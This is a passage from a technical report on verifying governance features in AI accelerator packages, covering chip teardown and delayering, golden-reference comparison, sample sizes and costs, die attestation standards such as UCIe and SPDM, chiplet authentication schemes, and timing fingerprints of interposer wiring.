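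The prover should not choose the units to be opened, since it would hand over good ones. TechInsights avoided this problem when it examined Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2 card carrying the processor and ground the processor down. A seller need not know that a card is going to a laboratory.

The next step is to remove the lid and the resin. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware, describes milling away the metal lid of a package that holds several dies. Laboratories mostly dissolve plastic packaging with acid. In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), the researchers drilled the heat sink off a processor and used fuming nitric acid to expose the die.

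Once the dies are exposed, the laboratory can check them against the declared list, including any dummy dies, which are normally blank silicon that fills space and helps keep the package flat. Huawei's original Ascend 910 had two dummy dies alongside a compute die, an I/O die and four memory stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A verifier would want to look inside at least one dummy die, because a die that is expected to be blank is a good place to hide a circuit.

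The laboratory usually has to destroy one unit by cross-sectioning it, which means cutting straight down through all the layers. Technicians examine the cut face to find each layer's thickness and material, then use this information to work out how to remove the layers from the other units. The laboratory therefore needs several identical units to study the circuit properly.

### Dies that do not come apart

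In a 2.5D package like the GB100, the laboratory can reach both compute dies from above once the lid is off. It can also heat the package and lift off a memory stack, as workshops that resell memory do, but it doesn't need to keep the stack working. It can then reach the stack's base die from below, which is much easier than grinding down from the top through eight or twelve memory dies.

A laboratory will probably not try to separate hybrid-bonded dies, but it can grind through the upper one. In AMD's MI300X, this means destroying a compute die to reach the I/O die underneath. To examine both, technicians must either image the compute die as they grind through it or open a second package. Removing more material also makes it harder to keep the surface level, and a tilted surface exposes different layers at its two ends.

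More memory may soon be built with hybrid bonding. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that Huawei will present a memory design that uses hybrid bonding to join the control die to a stack of five wafers at a chip conference in 2027. Only the conference programme describes the design so far. If Huawei uses the design in products, a laboratory could still grind down to the control die, but it could not take the stack apart into separate specimens.

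### Who made the die

A cross-section also helps to identify the factory. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) explains that an electron microscope can measure the dimensions and materials exposed by the cut, and that a laboratory can compare these with a database of known manufacturing processes to look for a match. Each foundry has its own combination of transistor spacing, wire spacing and layer thickness, which is hard to disguise because the whole process depends on it.

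Observers had assumed that SMIC, the Chinese foundry, made Huawei's Ascend 910B, but TechInsights identified TSMC's process in a cross-section of the chip. heise online listed three possible explanations. Huawei might have used dies stockpiled before September 2020, when TSMC says it stopped supplying the company. TSMC might still have been making them, directly or through a third party, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. Other evidence was needed to work out who had ordered the dies and when.

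### Two kinds of memory in one product

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received the newer Ascend 910C and completed its first analyses. It found TSMC dies, as Bloomberg reported in October, and HBM2E, an older generation of memory. According to 聯合新聞網's *華為AI晶片 戒不掉台積、三星…昇騰910C仍採用亞洲科技巨頭元件*, the memory came from Samsung in one version of the 910C and from SK hynix in another.

TSMC replied that the compute dies in the newly opened units looked like the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. A verifier would hope to make this kind of match between a die in one product and a known die from an earlier teardown.

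Units sold under one name can therefore differ inside. The accounts omit the number of units TechInsights opened, so they show that both kinds of memory exist in 910Cs but not in what proportion. Someone who opened only one unit would have wrongly reported a single supplier for the whole product.

The compute dies may vary too. Huawei has been trying to increase the number of 910Cs made by partners in China, according to 聯合新聞網, and TrendForce cites a report that SMIC was expected to contribute. A die made by SMIC would need its own layout and therefore its own reference, because the two foundries' design rules differ.

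The memory in Chinese accelerators will probably vary more while supply is short. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that chipmakers there increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, where a buyer takes what is available. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), Huawei designs its own memory for the Ascend 950 series but does not say who makes it, so opening a unit may be the only way for an outsider to find out.

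Phones show the same pattern. A Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor that found Samsung memory and, in some 16-gigabyte versions, memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. Manufacturers use more than one supplier to keep prices down and supplies steady. A verifier therefore cannot treat a difference between two units as evidence of cheating until it knows which differences the manufacturer has declared.

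### What a commercial laboratory does with stacked memory

TechInsights' work on Nvidia's B300 is the clearest published example of a commercial teardown of stacked memory. The firm removed the twelve-die Micron stack from an accelerator and examined it with X-rays, cross-sections, an electron microscope and delayering, which means removing a die's layers one at a time to image each. TechInsights says the analysis covers the joint with the interposer, all twelve memory dies and the controller die. The firm measured the spacing of the connections and the density of through-silicon vias, and identified the bonding materials, the underfill chemistry and the method used to cut the dies apart.

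Those measurements would help catch a substituted stack, because another memory maker's product would differ in several of them. A stack that a workshop had removed and reattached with different underfill might also differ. However, the analysis covers interconnect and packaging, and the published summary does not report a reconstruction of the base die's logic. The analysis suggests that a laboratory can tell who made a stack, but it doesn't show that a laboratory can find a governance circuit in the base die.

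### Delayering the die that carries the feature

To read a circuit, technicians alternate between removing a layer and imaging what lies underneath. They remove each layer by polishing it with abrasive and chemicals, etching it in liquid or plasma, or wearing it away with an ion beam. The surface has to stay flat across the area of interest, and removal has to stop before it damages the next layer. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) warns that a single scratch from a speck of dust can end work on a specimen.

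An electron microscope then photographs each layer in overlapping tiles, up to 1,000 of them according to Hepp and colleagues. Software stitches the tiles together, aligns the layers, picks out the wires and transistors, and produces a netlist, a list of the logic gates and their connections. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic, so people have to correct the result.

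The team that studied the x86 processor had a much smaller job because it wanted only the read-only memory that held the processor's internal code. It kept that region flat and let the rest of the die wear unevenly. It found the memory array at the seventh layer, where the position of a tiny metal plug encodes each bit. The researchers estimated that acquiring and processing the whole layout would have taken several months.

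Baker and colleagues note that in secure boot the firmware attests to its own integrity, so malicious firmware could hide its own changes. They suggest delayering the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that holds the first-stage loader. If that code is written into the metal, as it was in the x86 processor, a laboratory can read it without relying on the chip's own report.

As with X-rays, a known location saves most of the scanning. Suppose an electron microscope uses pixels 5 nanometres wide and records ten million of them a second. One layer of an 800 mm² die then takes

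8 × 10¹⁴ nm² ÷ 25 nm² = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels, or about 37 days.

Imaging fifteen wiring layers across the whole die would take about 18 months. A block of 400 square micrometres, the size of one of Petrie's security blocks, would take 1.6 seconds a layer. Both times rest on an assumed microscope speed and exclude moving and focusing, but the die's area is two million times the block's whatever the speed.

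Tracing the block's output to rule out a decoy takes longer. If a wire runs 20 millimetres across the die and the laboratory images a strip 10 micrometres wide along it, the strip covers 0.2 mm². At the same speed, that takes about 13 minutes a layer, or 3.3 hours for fifteen layers, which is manageable if the designer has to declare the wire's route. At the far end, the laboratory would also have to image enough of the surrounding logic to find anything that can override the signal, such as the OR gate in the licensing example. A specification that sends the signal to a few declared places would require much less imaging than one that scatters it across the chip.

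The fuses that could disable the block need imaging as well.

### Comparing the images with a golden reference

A golden reference is the trusted layout, image or measurement that the specimen has to match. The simplest reference is another unit. Two dies that match came from the same design, but they will also match if the designer left the feature out of every die.

The designer's layout file is a better reference, although it comes from a party the verifier may not trust. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the job between the laboratory, which confirms that the manufactured layout matches the claimed one, and somebody else, who confirms that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed circuit and adds nothing to it. The second party can extract the circuit from the layout, or rerun the design software that turned the circuit description into a layout. Rerunning the software may give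 a slightly different layout each time, and designing one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Both methods are more realistic for a small published block than for a whole accelerator.

How well the comparison works depends on the images and the software. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used electron-microscope images of the backs of four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. An earlier team had replaced six logic cells in each chip's design file, creating six mismatches with the image. That team's software found all six on the three older chips but only three on the 28-nanometre one, with between 6 and 343 false alarms per chip. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells by comparing the positions of the small metal contacts in each cell. They had 16 false alarms at 40 nanometres, 30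 at 90, 91 at 28 and more than 5,000 at 65, where bright spots in the images looked like contacts.

At 28 nanometres, the new method took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of human checking. Images from the back also suit the GB100, and taking them does not require removing the wiring layers. They show which cells are present but not how the upper wiring connects them, so detecting a change to that wiring alone would still require delayering.

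Some cells would be hard to tell apart even with better software. In every cell library they studied, Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different things but look practically the same in these images. They found more of these cells at 28 nanometres and expect the problem to be worse in newer processes. However, designers can avoid them. Excluding them from a 28-nanometre processor design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and had a similarly small effect on speed and power. A standard for governance features could require designers to exclude these cells, at least from the feature's own block.

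The chips in these tests differ from current accelerators. Most published studies of opened chips that state a process cover 180 to 28 nanometres. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in Blackwell, and none on the gate-all-around transistors starting to replace them. Commercial and government laboratories are probably well ahead, since TechInsights could identify a 7-nanometre process, but they have not published detection rates for altered circuits.

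### Working in parallel

Baker and colleagues propose delayering and scanning a random sample of chips. To address the objection that this would be too slow to catch an alteration in time, they suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module, and working in parallel. A laboratory could prepare a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scan all the layers at once. It could also scan the same layer of several chips at once and combine the images to remove noise. Or it could divide up a single layer, either by slicing the chip or by using many electron beams. They mention that machines for writing photomasks already use 260,000 beams. Working in parallel would require more equipment, more sophisticated equipment and more destroyed chips.

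Using a separate copy of the package for each layer assumes that the copies are identical, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. Suppose one package in ten has a change in a single layer. If the laboratory spreads 15 packages over 15 layers, it examines only one package at the altered layer, and the chance that this package is an altered one is 10 per cent. Examining 29 packages at every layer this way would take 29 × 15 = 435 packages. Separate copies make sense for building a reference quickly from one trusted batch, but for testing a sample it is better to take each package through all the relevant layers and process many packages in parallel.

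### How many packages to open

If a share p of the packages is altered, a random sample of n packages misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5 per cent or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

That gives 29 packages if 10 per cent are altered, 299 if 1 per cent are, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. The total number of packages hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A plant that makes four million accelerators a year needs about the same size of sample as one that makes 100,000.

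The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered package it opens. If it missed half of them at random, the sample needed when 10 per cent of packages are altered would rise from 29 to 59. But misses are unlikely to be random. If a prover used a cell that looks like the approved one, the laboratory would miss it in every package, however many it opened.

The sample size of 29 also assumes that the packages are independent draws. If a prover altered the compute die by using a second set of masks, whole wafers would carry the change. If all 29 packages came from one wafer, they would amount to little more than one observation, so the verifier should use the die records to spread the sample over many wafers. Masks for a leading process are also expensive, so a prover is unlikely to order a set for a few dozen dies. Blowing a fuse costs almost nothing, so a prover could confine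 that alteration to a very small share of packages.

The verifier must open even more packages if they come from several plants and suppliers. Suppose two assembly sites each use memory from three makers, which gives six groups of equal size. If 10 per cent of the packages in one group are altered, then 1.7 per cent of all packages are altered, and a random sample of 29 would find an altered package about 39 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one whichever group is affected, the verifier needs to open 29 from each group, or 174 in total.

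This multiplication is necessary only if the verifier wants assurance about every group. A verifier who cares only about the total number of altered accelerators can sample the whole population at random, whether or not the alterations are concentrated. But if one site supplies a single customer or country, a 10 per cent share of altered accelerators at that site matters even if the overall share is low.

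The groups should also depend on where the feature sits. If it is in the compute die, they should reflect the die's foundry and the package's assembly site, not the memory supplier. If it is in the base die, each memory maker is a separate group. The common base die that Nvidia reportedly plans would not reduce the number of groups, because each maker would still stack its memory in its own plant.

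### What the sample costs

The Standard reports that Huawei's most advanced accelerator card, the Ascend 950DT, costs more than 250,000 yuan. That is about $37,200 at the exchange rate Tom's Hardware uses, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The table uses this price for the sample, and its last two columns show the example's two sites and three memory makers.

| Share altered | Packages, one group | Cost | Packages, six groups | Cost |
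|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.1 million | 174 | $6.5 million |
| 1% | 299 | $11 million | 1,794 | $67 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $111 million | 17,970 | $668 million |

The older Ascend 910C costs more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, so a sample of those would cost less than half as much.

The smallest share of altered accelerators that a sample should be able to detect depends on how many would matter. Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. In a fleet of four million, 1 per cent is 40,000 accelerators, enough for a very large hidden cluster, and 0.1 per cent is 4,000, about the scale that concerns them. A verifier of a fleet that size would therefore need the 2,995-package sample. At $111 million, the sample is expensive for an inspection agency, but it is less than a tenth of a per cent of the fleet's cost, which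 would be about $149 billion at the same price per package.

Laboratory time is harder to get. At the microscope speed assumed earlier, fully imaging both compute dies in 299 packages would take one microscope about 900 years. Imaging only the block and a strip along its output wire would take about 2,000 hours, or 83 days, and preparing the 598 dies would probably take longer.

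## Asking the dies to identify themselves

Even a large sample of opened packages leaves almost the whole fleet unexamined. Electronic authentication can cover the rest. A verifier can query every working accelerator over a network every day and get each reply in well under a second. But the reply comes from the prover's own hardware, and a correct one is direct evidence only that some circuit could use a particular secret key. The verifier has to infer everything else about the die from how the key got there.

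### One exchange, step by step

A die that can identify itself holds a private key, a secret number with which it signs messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes three sources for the private key: the maker can load it from outside, the die can generate it with its own random-number circuit, or a physical unclonable function (PUF) can supply it. A PUF is a circuit whose response depends on random manufacturing variation, so two dies from the same masks give different responses. A die with a PUF can regenerate its key at each start instead of storing it, which makes the key harder to copy.

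The maker then issues a certificate, a short document that pairs the die's public key with its model and serial number. The maker signs the certificate with its private key, and a verifier needs only the maker's public key to check it.

Take an invented package with two compute dies and a licensing chiplet. One compute die is the anchor, the package's root of trust. The exchange could run like this:

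1. The outside verifier sends the anchor a fresh random number, N.
2. The anchor makes a separate challenge for each of the other dies by hashing N together with the die's position i, so that cᵢ = H(N, i). A hash function turns any data into a short value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
3. Each die signs its challenge together with its measurements mᵢ, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and returns the signature with its certificate.
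4. The anchor checks the certificates and signatures.
5. The anchor compares the set of dies with a policy, a list of the combinations that may start. If the set is not on the list, the anchor withholds the firmware that the other dies need.
6. The anchor signs N, its own measurements and all the replies, and sends the bundle to the verifier.

Because N is new each time, replaying a recorded reply fails. If one die signed for two positions, the same serial number would appear twice. The policy can accept approved variants, such as two revisions of the compute die, and still refuse a package without a licensing chiplet.

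An outside verifier should repeat the anchor's checks on the bundle, because the prover may have designed the anchor and written its firmware. A package that enforces its own policy protects an honest owner from a bad supplier, but a governance agreement has to guard against the owner or the designer.

### What the UCIe and SPDM standards provide

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for links between dies, including dies from different companies. *ToSHI*, a survey by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues of the security risks in multi-die packages, found that UCIe 1.0 gave package designers no security policies or methods and relied on those of the older PCIe and CXL standards. A year later, the UCIe Consortium's conference tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) set out requirements similar to the exchange above. The anchor die must contain the root of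 trust that measures the other chiplets and attests to them. Every chiplet needs a smaller local root of trust, which enforces the security policies that the anchor loads. Secret keys must be encrypted when they pass between chiplets.

Later versions of UCIe provide the channels for asking dies to identify themselves. Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* describes a management network inside the package. A director discovers and configures the chiplets and acts as the network's root of trust. A bridge connects the network to an external interface such as PCIe, so the director's results can leave the package. Some chiplets have no direct connection to the package's pins, so an outsider can reach them only through other dies.

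A die in the middle of a chain could alter messages that pass through it. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* partly addresses this by extending the side channel's reach to as much as 100 millimetres, which makes it practical to wire the director directly to each chiplet. The director also loads the other chiplets' first updatable firmware, so it could withhold that firmware from a package that fails the policy.

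None of this gives a chiplet a verifiable identity by itself. Cadence explains that the system assigns each chiplet an ID during start-up and uses it as an address for routing messages. A substitute die would get an ID in the same way. Das Sharma describes the management features of UCIe 2.0 as optional, so a UCIe link between two dies does not show that either can authenticate itself.

The newest provisions come closer. UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* summarises an addition to the standard that defines a security module for chiplets, the Chiplet Trust Agent, and a set of life stages: manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. A chiplet reports its stage, and the package's Security Director can control the chiplet's test and debug access. Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State, included in version 4.0, lets the Security Director check cryptographically that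 a chiplet is in the expected state at start-up and during operation. Version 4.0 also protects management messages against unauthorised changes.

The check uses symmetric keys, so the same secret both creates an authentication code and checks it. Symmetric cryptography needs much less circuitry than signatures, which suits a standard whose designers wanted to avoid putting a processor in every chiplet. But it also lets the Security Director create any code that it can check. If the Director forwarded a chiplet's code to an outside verifier, the verifier could not tell which of the two had produced it. The verifier's only evidence would be the Director's own signature, however many chiplets took part.

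The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard can carry evidence that an outsider checks directly. DMTF, an industry body for system-management standards, publishes SPDM, which defines the messages one component uses to query another. An earlier edition, DMTF's *DSP0274 1.1.0b*, lists the main exchanges. The two components establish which security features they share, one authenticates the other's identity, and the querying component obtains measurements of firmware and configuration. They can then open an encrypted session. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (August 2024) is a revision of version 1.2. Because SPDM supports certificates and signatures, a director could pass on a chiplet's signed reply without being able to forge it.

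The UCIe tutorial places SPDM in the management layer of a chiplet's firmware. SPDM specifies how to query a die's identity and state, but not what its circuits must contain, so a maker can implement it perfectly on a die that lacks the governance feature.

### What accelerators on sale can prove

Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Each GPU holds a private key that Nvidia writes into fuses at the factory, and a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's certificate authority. A customer's software sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report with measurements of its firmware and configuration. The customer compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes, or asks an Nvidia service to do so. The GPU and its driver software use SPDM to set up their encrypted session.

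This is good evidence that a customer is connected to a GPU that Nvidia certified and that runs approved firmware. Nvidia designed the system to protect customers from a data centre's operator. Nvidia also certifies the GPU, designs the die and supplies the reference values, so the report gives no independent evidence against Nvidia.

The report covers less inside the package. Nvidia publicly describes each GPU as having one identity and treats the package as a security boundary. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, for example, data is encrypted on its way into the package but not in the HBM. Software treats the two dies of a GB100 as one GPU, and Nvidia's public descriptions don't establish whether the second die has its own key or mention any signature from a memory stack or a bridge.

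AMD has published less detail. It advertises trusted firmware and hardware integrity checks for its MI350 accelerators, but that description doesn't specify which dies take part. This matters more for AMD's packages than for Nvidia's because a design like the MI300X has twelve logic dies that could each hold a key. A signature from one die would be evidence about the other eleven only if that die had authenticated them first.

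A standard HBM stack has an identity register that holds its serial number and other details, such as its maker and date of manufacture. These values are unsigned, so a substitute base die could return the same ones. The register can help trace an accidental mix-up, but it does not authenticate the stack.

In a GB100, this means that at most two of the 74 dies can sign anything, as far as public information goes.

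UCIe could eventually narrow the gap. Version 4.0 standardises the connection between processors and the logic dies of on-package memory, which would give a custom base die a standard way to send replies. But the consortium does not say in its summary that the new state reporting applies to memory. Blackwell and the MI300X also use their designers' own die-to-die links instead of UCIe.

### Schemes that spread the checking

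If every check runs through one die, an attacker who controls that die controls the result. A research team at the University of Central Florida and Louisiana State University designed three schemes to reduce this dependence.

*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) is mainly meant to hide each maker's secret from the company that assembles the package. Each chiplet contains a circuit that produces a signature, here meaning a fixed identifying pattern of bits rather than a public-key signature. A second circuit garbles the pattern, replacing each bit with random-looking values, and a third hashes the result. One trusted chiplet from the integrator, the company that designs the whole package, compares the output with what the maker supplied, without handling the original pattern. If they match, it stores the hash in permanent memory and compares against it at every later start. The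 scheme sends its messages over standard test wiring, including wiring that follows IEEE 1838, a standard for test access to stacked dies.

Comparing a chiplet's reply against a stored hash works only if the chiplet scrambles its pattern the same way every time, but an impostor could record a reply that never changes and play it back. The design relies on fresh random values to prevent replay, and an evaluator would want to see how the hardware uses them while still producing a reply that matches the stored hash.

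*AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) removes the single checker. Several integrator chiplets first authenticate one another, and then a group of them checks each remaining chiplet. Each integrator holds only a share of the secret reference. Every session includes a fresh random number. If a chiplet fails the check, a different group checks it again, over different wires where possible, to find out whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault.

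Distributing the checks among chiplets helps when an attacker has compromised one integrator chiplet. It helps much less when the integrator is the prover, because all the checkers then come from the party the verifier distrusts. In a GB100, the only dies that could share the checks are two from the same designer. Distributing them would help more if different companies supplied the checkers, or if the verifier supplied one.

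*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) moves the checker into the interposer. It needs a reconfigurable interposer, whose wiring runs through switches that a controller can set. The controller sends signals along two routes of similar length and records which arrives first. Manufacturing variation determines the order, so many such comparisons produce a pattern specific to that interposer. During enrolment, a supervised registration at the packaging plant, each chiplet combines its identity and its maker's secret with a hash of this pattern, and the interposer stores the result.

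At start-up, the interposer and a chiplet run a two-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that lets both sides calculate a result without revealing their inputs. It confirms that the chiplet still has the secret it enrolled with this interposer. If somebody moved the chiplet to another package, the interposer's pattern would differ and the check would fail. This is the only one of the three schemes that ties a die's identity to its package.

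| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the checking | One integrator chiplet | A group of integrator chiplets | The interposer |
| Main assumptions | That chiplet is trustworthy, and makers supply correct references | Signatures are hard to copy, and most of the group is sound | Enrolment is trustworthy, and the interposer is reconfigurable |
| Added chiplet area | 1.15 to 7.92%, average 3.05% | 0.48 to 2.02% | 0.48 to 2.02%, plus up to 0.23% for the interposer |
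| Added chiplet power | 2.1 to 34.1% | 0.13 to 1.83% | 0.13 to 1.83%, plus up to 0.072% for the interposer |
| Time | 96 to 192 clock cycles | Under 1 microsecond | About 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet |
| Evidence | Circuit synthesis and simulation | Circuit synthesis and simulation | Circuit synthesis and simulation |

Nobody has reported a fabricated chip for any of the three. The team wrote the circuits in a hardware description language and used design software to estimate their size, power and speed with a 14-nanometre cell library. For InterPUF, the team says it has not built a prototype in silicon or on reprogrammable chips.

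The percentages need care, because the papers give different sizes for the same five open-source designs. The processor core CVA6 covers 1.27 mm² in the SAFE-SiP paper and 0.35 mm² in the AuthenTree paper. The absolute areas are easier to compare. AuthenTree adds about 0.007 mm² per chiplet, and SAFE-SiP about 0.1 mm² at its stronger setting. On an 800 mm² compute die, AuthenTree's circuit would take

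0.007 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.0009 per cent

of the area. SAFE-SiP's 34 per cent power overhead comes from a core that uses only 13 milliwatts. If these estimates are even roughly right, cost is no reason to leave authentication out of an accelerator.

The security tests are weaker evidence. AuthenTree flipped bits in a signature and measured how much the hash changed. It also left out one checker's share and found that the result no longer matched. Both outcomes follow from the known properties of the hash function, and neither experiment involved an attacker trying to bypass the protocol.

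The InterPUF tests go further but were run on a software model of five chips. Repeated readings agreed about 98 per cent of the time, and a statistical model trained on 8,000 challenges and responses predicted new responses no better than chance. These results justify building a prototype but don't predict how it would perform, because real interposers age, heat up unevenly and share power supplies with electrically noisy components.

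### What a valid signature proves

Even if a compute die returns a correct signature with a valid certificate, the verifier could be wrong to conclude that the die contains the approved circuit, including the governance feature, and that this circuit controls the accelerator. This can happen in four ways.

**The die maker is untrustworthy.** A designer can leave out the governance feature, keep the signing circuit and certify the altered die as the approved model, and every signature will be valid. The papers on all three schemes acknowledge this limit. SAFE-SiP verifies where a chiplet came from, not whether its maker is trustworthy, and it would miss malicious circuitry that leaves the signature circuit intact. AuthenTree leaves detecting such circuitry to other tests, and InterPUF excludes chiplets that are malicious by design.

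A compromised die can also attack its neighbours after passing its identity check. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes an attack in which a single compromised chiplet opens a high-bandwidth channel for leaking data from a system that appears secure.

SAFE-SiP relies on testing after manufacture to deal with altered dies. But Vashistha and colleagues point out that a package designer who buys chiplets lacks the layouts and test patterns needed to validate them. The foundry has both but could have altered the dies, so they conclude that only the chiplet's designer can validate them. For a verifier to do so, an agreement would have to give it the approved layout.

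The verifier could also control which dies get certificates. Inspectors would take sample dies from a wafer lot, delayer them and compare them with the layout. They would watch the factory load keys into the rest of the lot, and the verifier, not the maker, would sign the certificates. Years later, a valid signature from a die in a data centre would link it to a lot that inspectors had examined. The verifier would still rely on the quality of the examination and the uniformity of the lot, but no longer on the maker's word.

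A private key copied from an approved die will also work in an altered one. Giving every die a different key limits the damage. If a prover copies one key into 500 altered dies, all 500 present the same serial number, and a verifier who compares serial numbers across every site will accept at most one. This comparison requires a central register, because inspectors at two data centres could each see the number once and not notice the duplicate.

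A leak of the maker's certificate-signing key is far worse, since the thief can then issue any number of new identities. The natural defence is a register of the serial numbers that the foundry reported at wafer test. The verifier would accept only those numbers, so a forged certificate for a die that never existed would fail. Dies that enter the scrap account must also be removed from the register, or the key from a broken die could be used in an altered one. UCIe's end-of-life stage could mark a scrapped die electronically, if the prover could not reverse the setting.

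AuthenTree and InterPUF avoid storing a fixed secret by assuming PUFs or similar sources. This protects against an attacker who reads the key from memory, but not one who extracts it while the die is using it. Attackers will also look for the die that is easiest to compromise. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* warns that I/O chiplets and partner-supplied dies may have weaker key management and debug controls than the main processor. A policy should therefore reject a package if any die that matters fails authentication, even if most dies pass.

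**An approved die answers for an altered one.** The altered die in the package forwards the challenge over a network to an approved die elsewhere and returns that die's signature, so no key has to leak. The fresh random number in the challenge doesn't prevent this, because the approved die signs it in real time.

One proposed defence against relays is a time limit. Suppose a signature takes a millisecond and the time varies by 1 per cent, or 10 microseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 2 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so the delay from a relay to a building up to a kilometre away would be indistinguishable from normal variation. A time limit would expose a relay to another continent but not one inside the same data centre.

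A better defence is to tie the identity check to the accelerator's work. SPDM lets the two sides set up an encrypted session during the check. If all later data between the dies is encrypted with that session's keys, the approved die has to process the data as well as provide the signature, and the relay has to carry all of it. At 900 gigabytes a second, the H100's bandwidth to other GPUs, that is much harder than forwarding a short message. Small control messages would still be easy to relay, so a licensing chiplet that sends only an occasional permission gains little from an encrypted link.

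InterPUF physically ties a chiplet's stored identity to one interposer, so the identity doesn't work with any other. Delay and impedance fingerprints, measured directly from the package's wiring, are another way to tie a die to its place in the package.

The licensing chiplet from the earlier example would pass every check in this section, because it is genuine, its key has not leaked, and it sits in the right package. But the compute dies ignore it when the firmware sets the debug bit D.

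Attestation makes this cheat harder. If the compute dies also sign measurements of their firmware, firmware that sets D will produce an unfamiliar hash, and the verifier would reject the package. UCIe's control of debug access could also help if D were a debug setting that the standard covers. Both defences fail when the designer hides the bit from the measuring circuit, or puts the trigger into firmware that the verifier has already approved. The accelerator therefore has to be designed to depend on the signing die, and a verifier can confirm that dependence only from the layout.

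### Parts that have no means to reply

A passive interposer or bridge has no transistors, so no protocol can authenticate it directly. The other dies' signatures contain no evidence about the wiring between them, so two compute dies and a licensing chiplet may all authenticate correctly even if an extra wire in the interposer carries traffic around the licensing chiplet.

One proposal is to add transistors to the interposer, making it active. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* puts the root of trust and all the extra circuitry there, so that package designers can use chiplets from companies they don't fully trust. An active interposer, like an active bridge, would be another die to inspect at the bottom of the package. It would also require a change in manufacturing practice, since most interposers still use fixed wiring and reconfigurable ones remain a research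 topic, according to the InterPUF paper.

Makers use the transistors in a memory die for storage and the circuits that serve it, and an ordinary HBM memory die has no signing circuit. The practical place for one is the base die, at least where the memory maker has moved that die to a logic process.

Even then, only the base die would sign, and stacking different memory dies on a genuine base die would not affect its key. This hardly matters for a governance feature in the base die, because that is the die the verifier needs to identify. If a feature elsewhere depends on the amount of memory in the package, the verifier would have to rely on the base die's report of the dies above it and check that report against an X-ray count.

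The base die's key also has to be loaded at the right time. If the foundry loaded it at wafer test, before shipping the die to the memory maker, the verifier could track the die's identity from the foundry to the memory maker and then to the packaging plant. If the memory maker loaded it after stacking, the signature would provide no evidence about which base die had arrived from the foundry.

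## Measuring the assembled package to detect a later swap

A signature proves only that some die holds a key, and a plain interposer cannot produce one. Physical measurements of the package avoid both problems. The time a signal takes to cross from one die to the next and the way the dies' shared power supply responds when one of them draws current both depend on the transistors, joints and wires of that individual package. If someone measures these properties at assembly and again years later, a large difference suggests that a part has changed.

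The first measurement, taken at enrolment, becomes the package's golden reference. Later comparisons can reveal only what has changed since then, so they can detect a swap made in transit, in a data centre or during repair.

### Timing the wires between two dies

In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb (2022) turned the delays between dies into a PUF. They used FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can configure after manufacture, because these gave them free control over the clocks. The FPGA they used, the VU9P from Xilinx (now part of AMD), has three logic dies side by side on a passive silicon interposer, with 17,280 wires crossing each boundary between neighbouring dies.

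To time one wire, the sending die transmits a pseudo-random string of bits, and the receiving die generates the same string for comparison. The receiving die then shifts its own clock in steps of 14.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If it samples the wire too early, a bit that has just changed from 0 to 1 still reads as 0, so the sample fails. The delay is the point at which half the samples fail. On Deric and Holcomb's example wire, the failure rates at three consecutive steps were 87, 48 and 12 per cent, which put the delay at about 668 picoseconds.

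A single delay also includes variation in the clock wiring. They therefore measured 288 wires, grouped them into 144 pairs and kept only the difference D between the two delays in each pair. Anything that slows both wires equally cancels out. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the changes in all 144 differences:

distance = |D₁ − D₁′| + |D₂ − D₂′| + … + |D₁₄₄ − D₁₄₄′|

Deric and Holcomb rented 20 FPGAs through Amazon's cloud service and measured each 100 times. They then compared 10,000 random pairs of measurements from the same FPGA and 10,000 from different FPGAs. Measurements of the same FPGA were 68.3 picoseconds apart on average and never more than 124.0. Measurements of different FPGAs were 847.7 picoseconds apart on average and never less than 686.1. The circuit took up about 0.3 per cent of the FPGA's logic.

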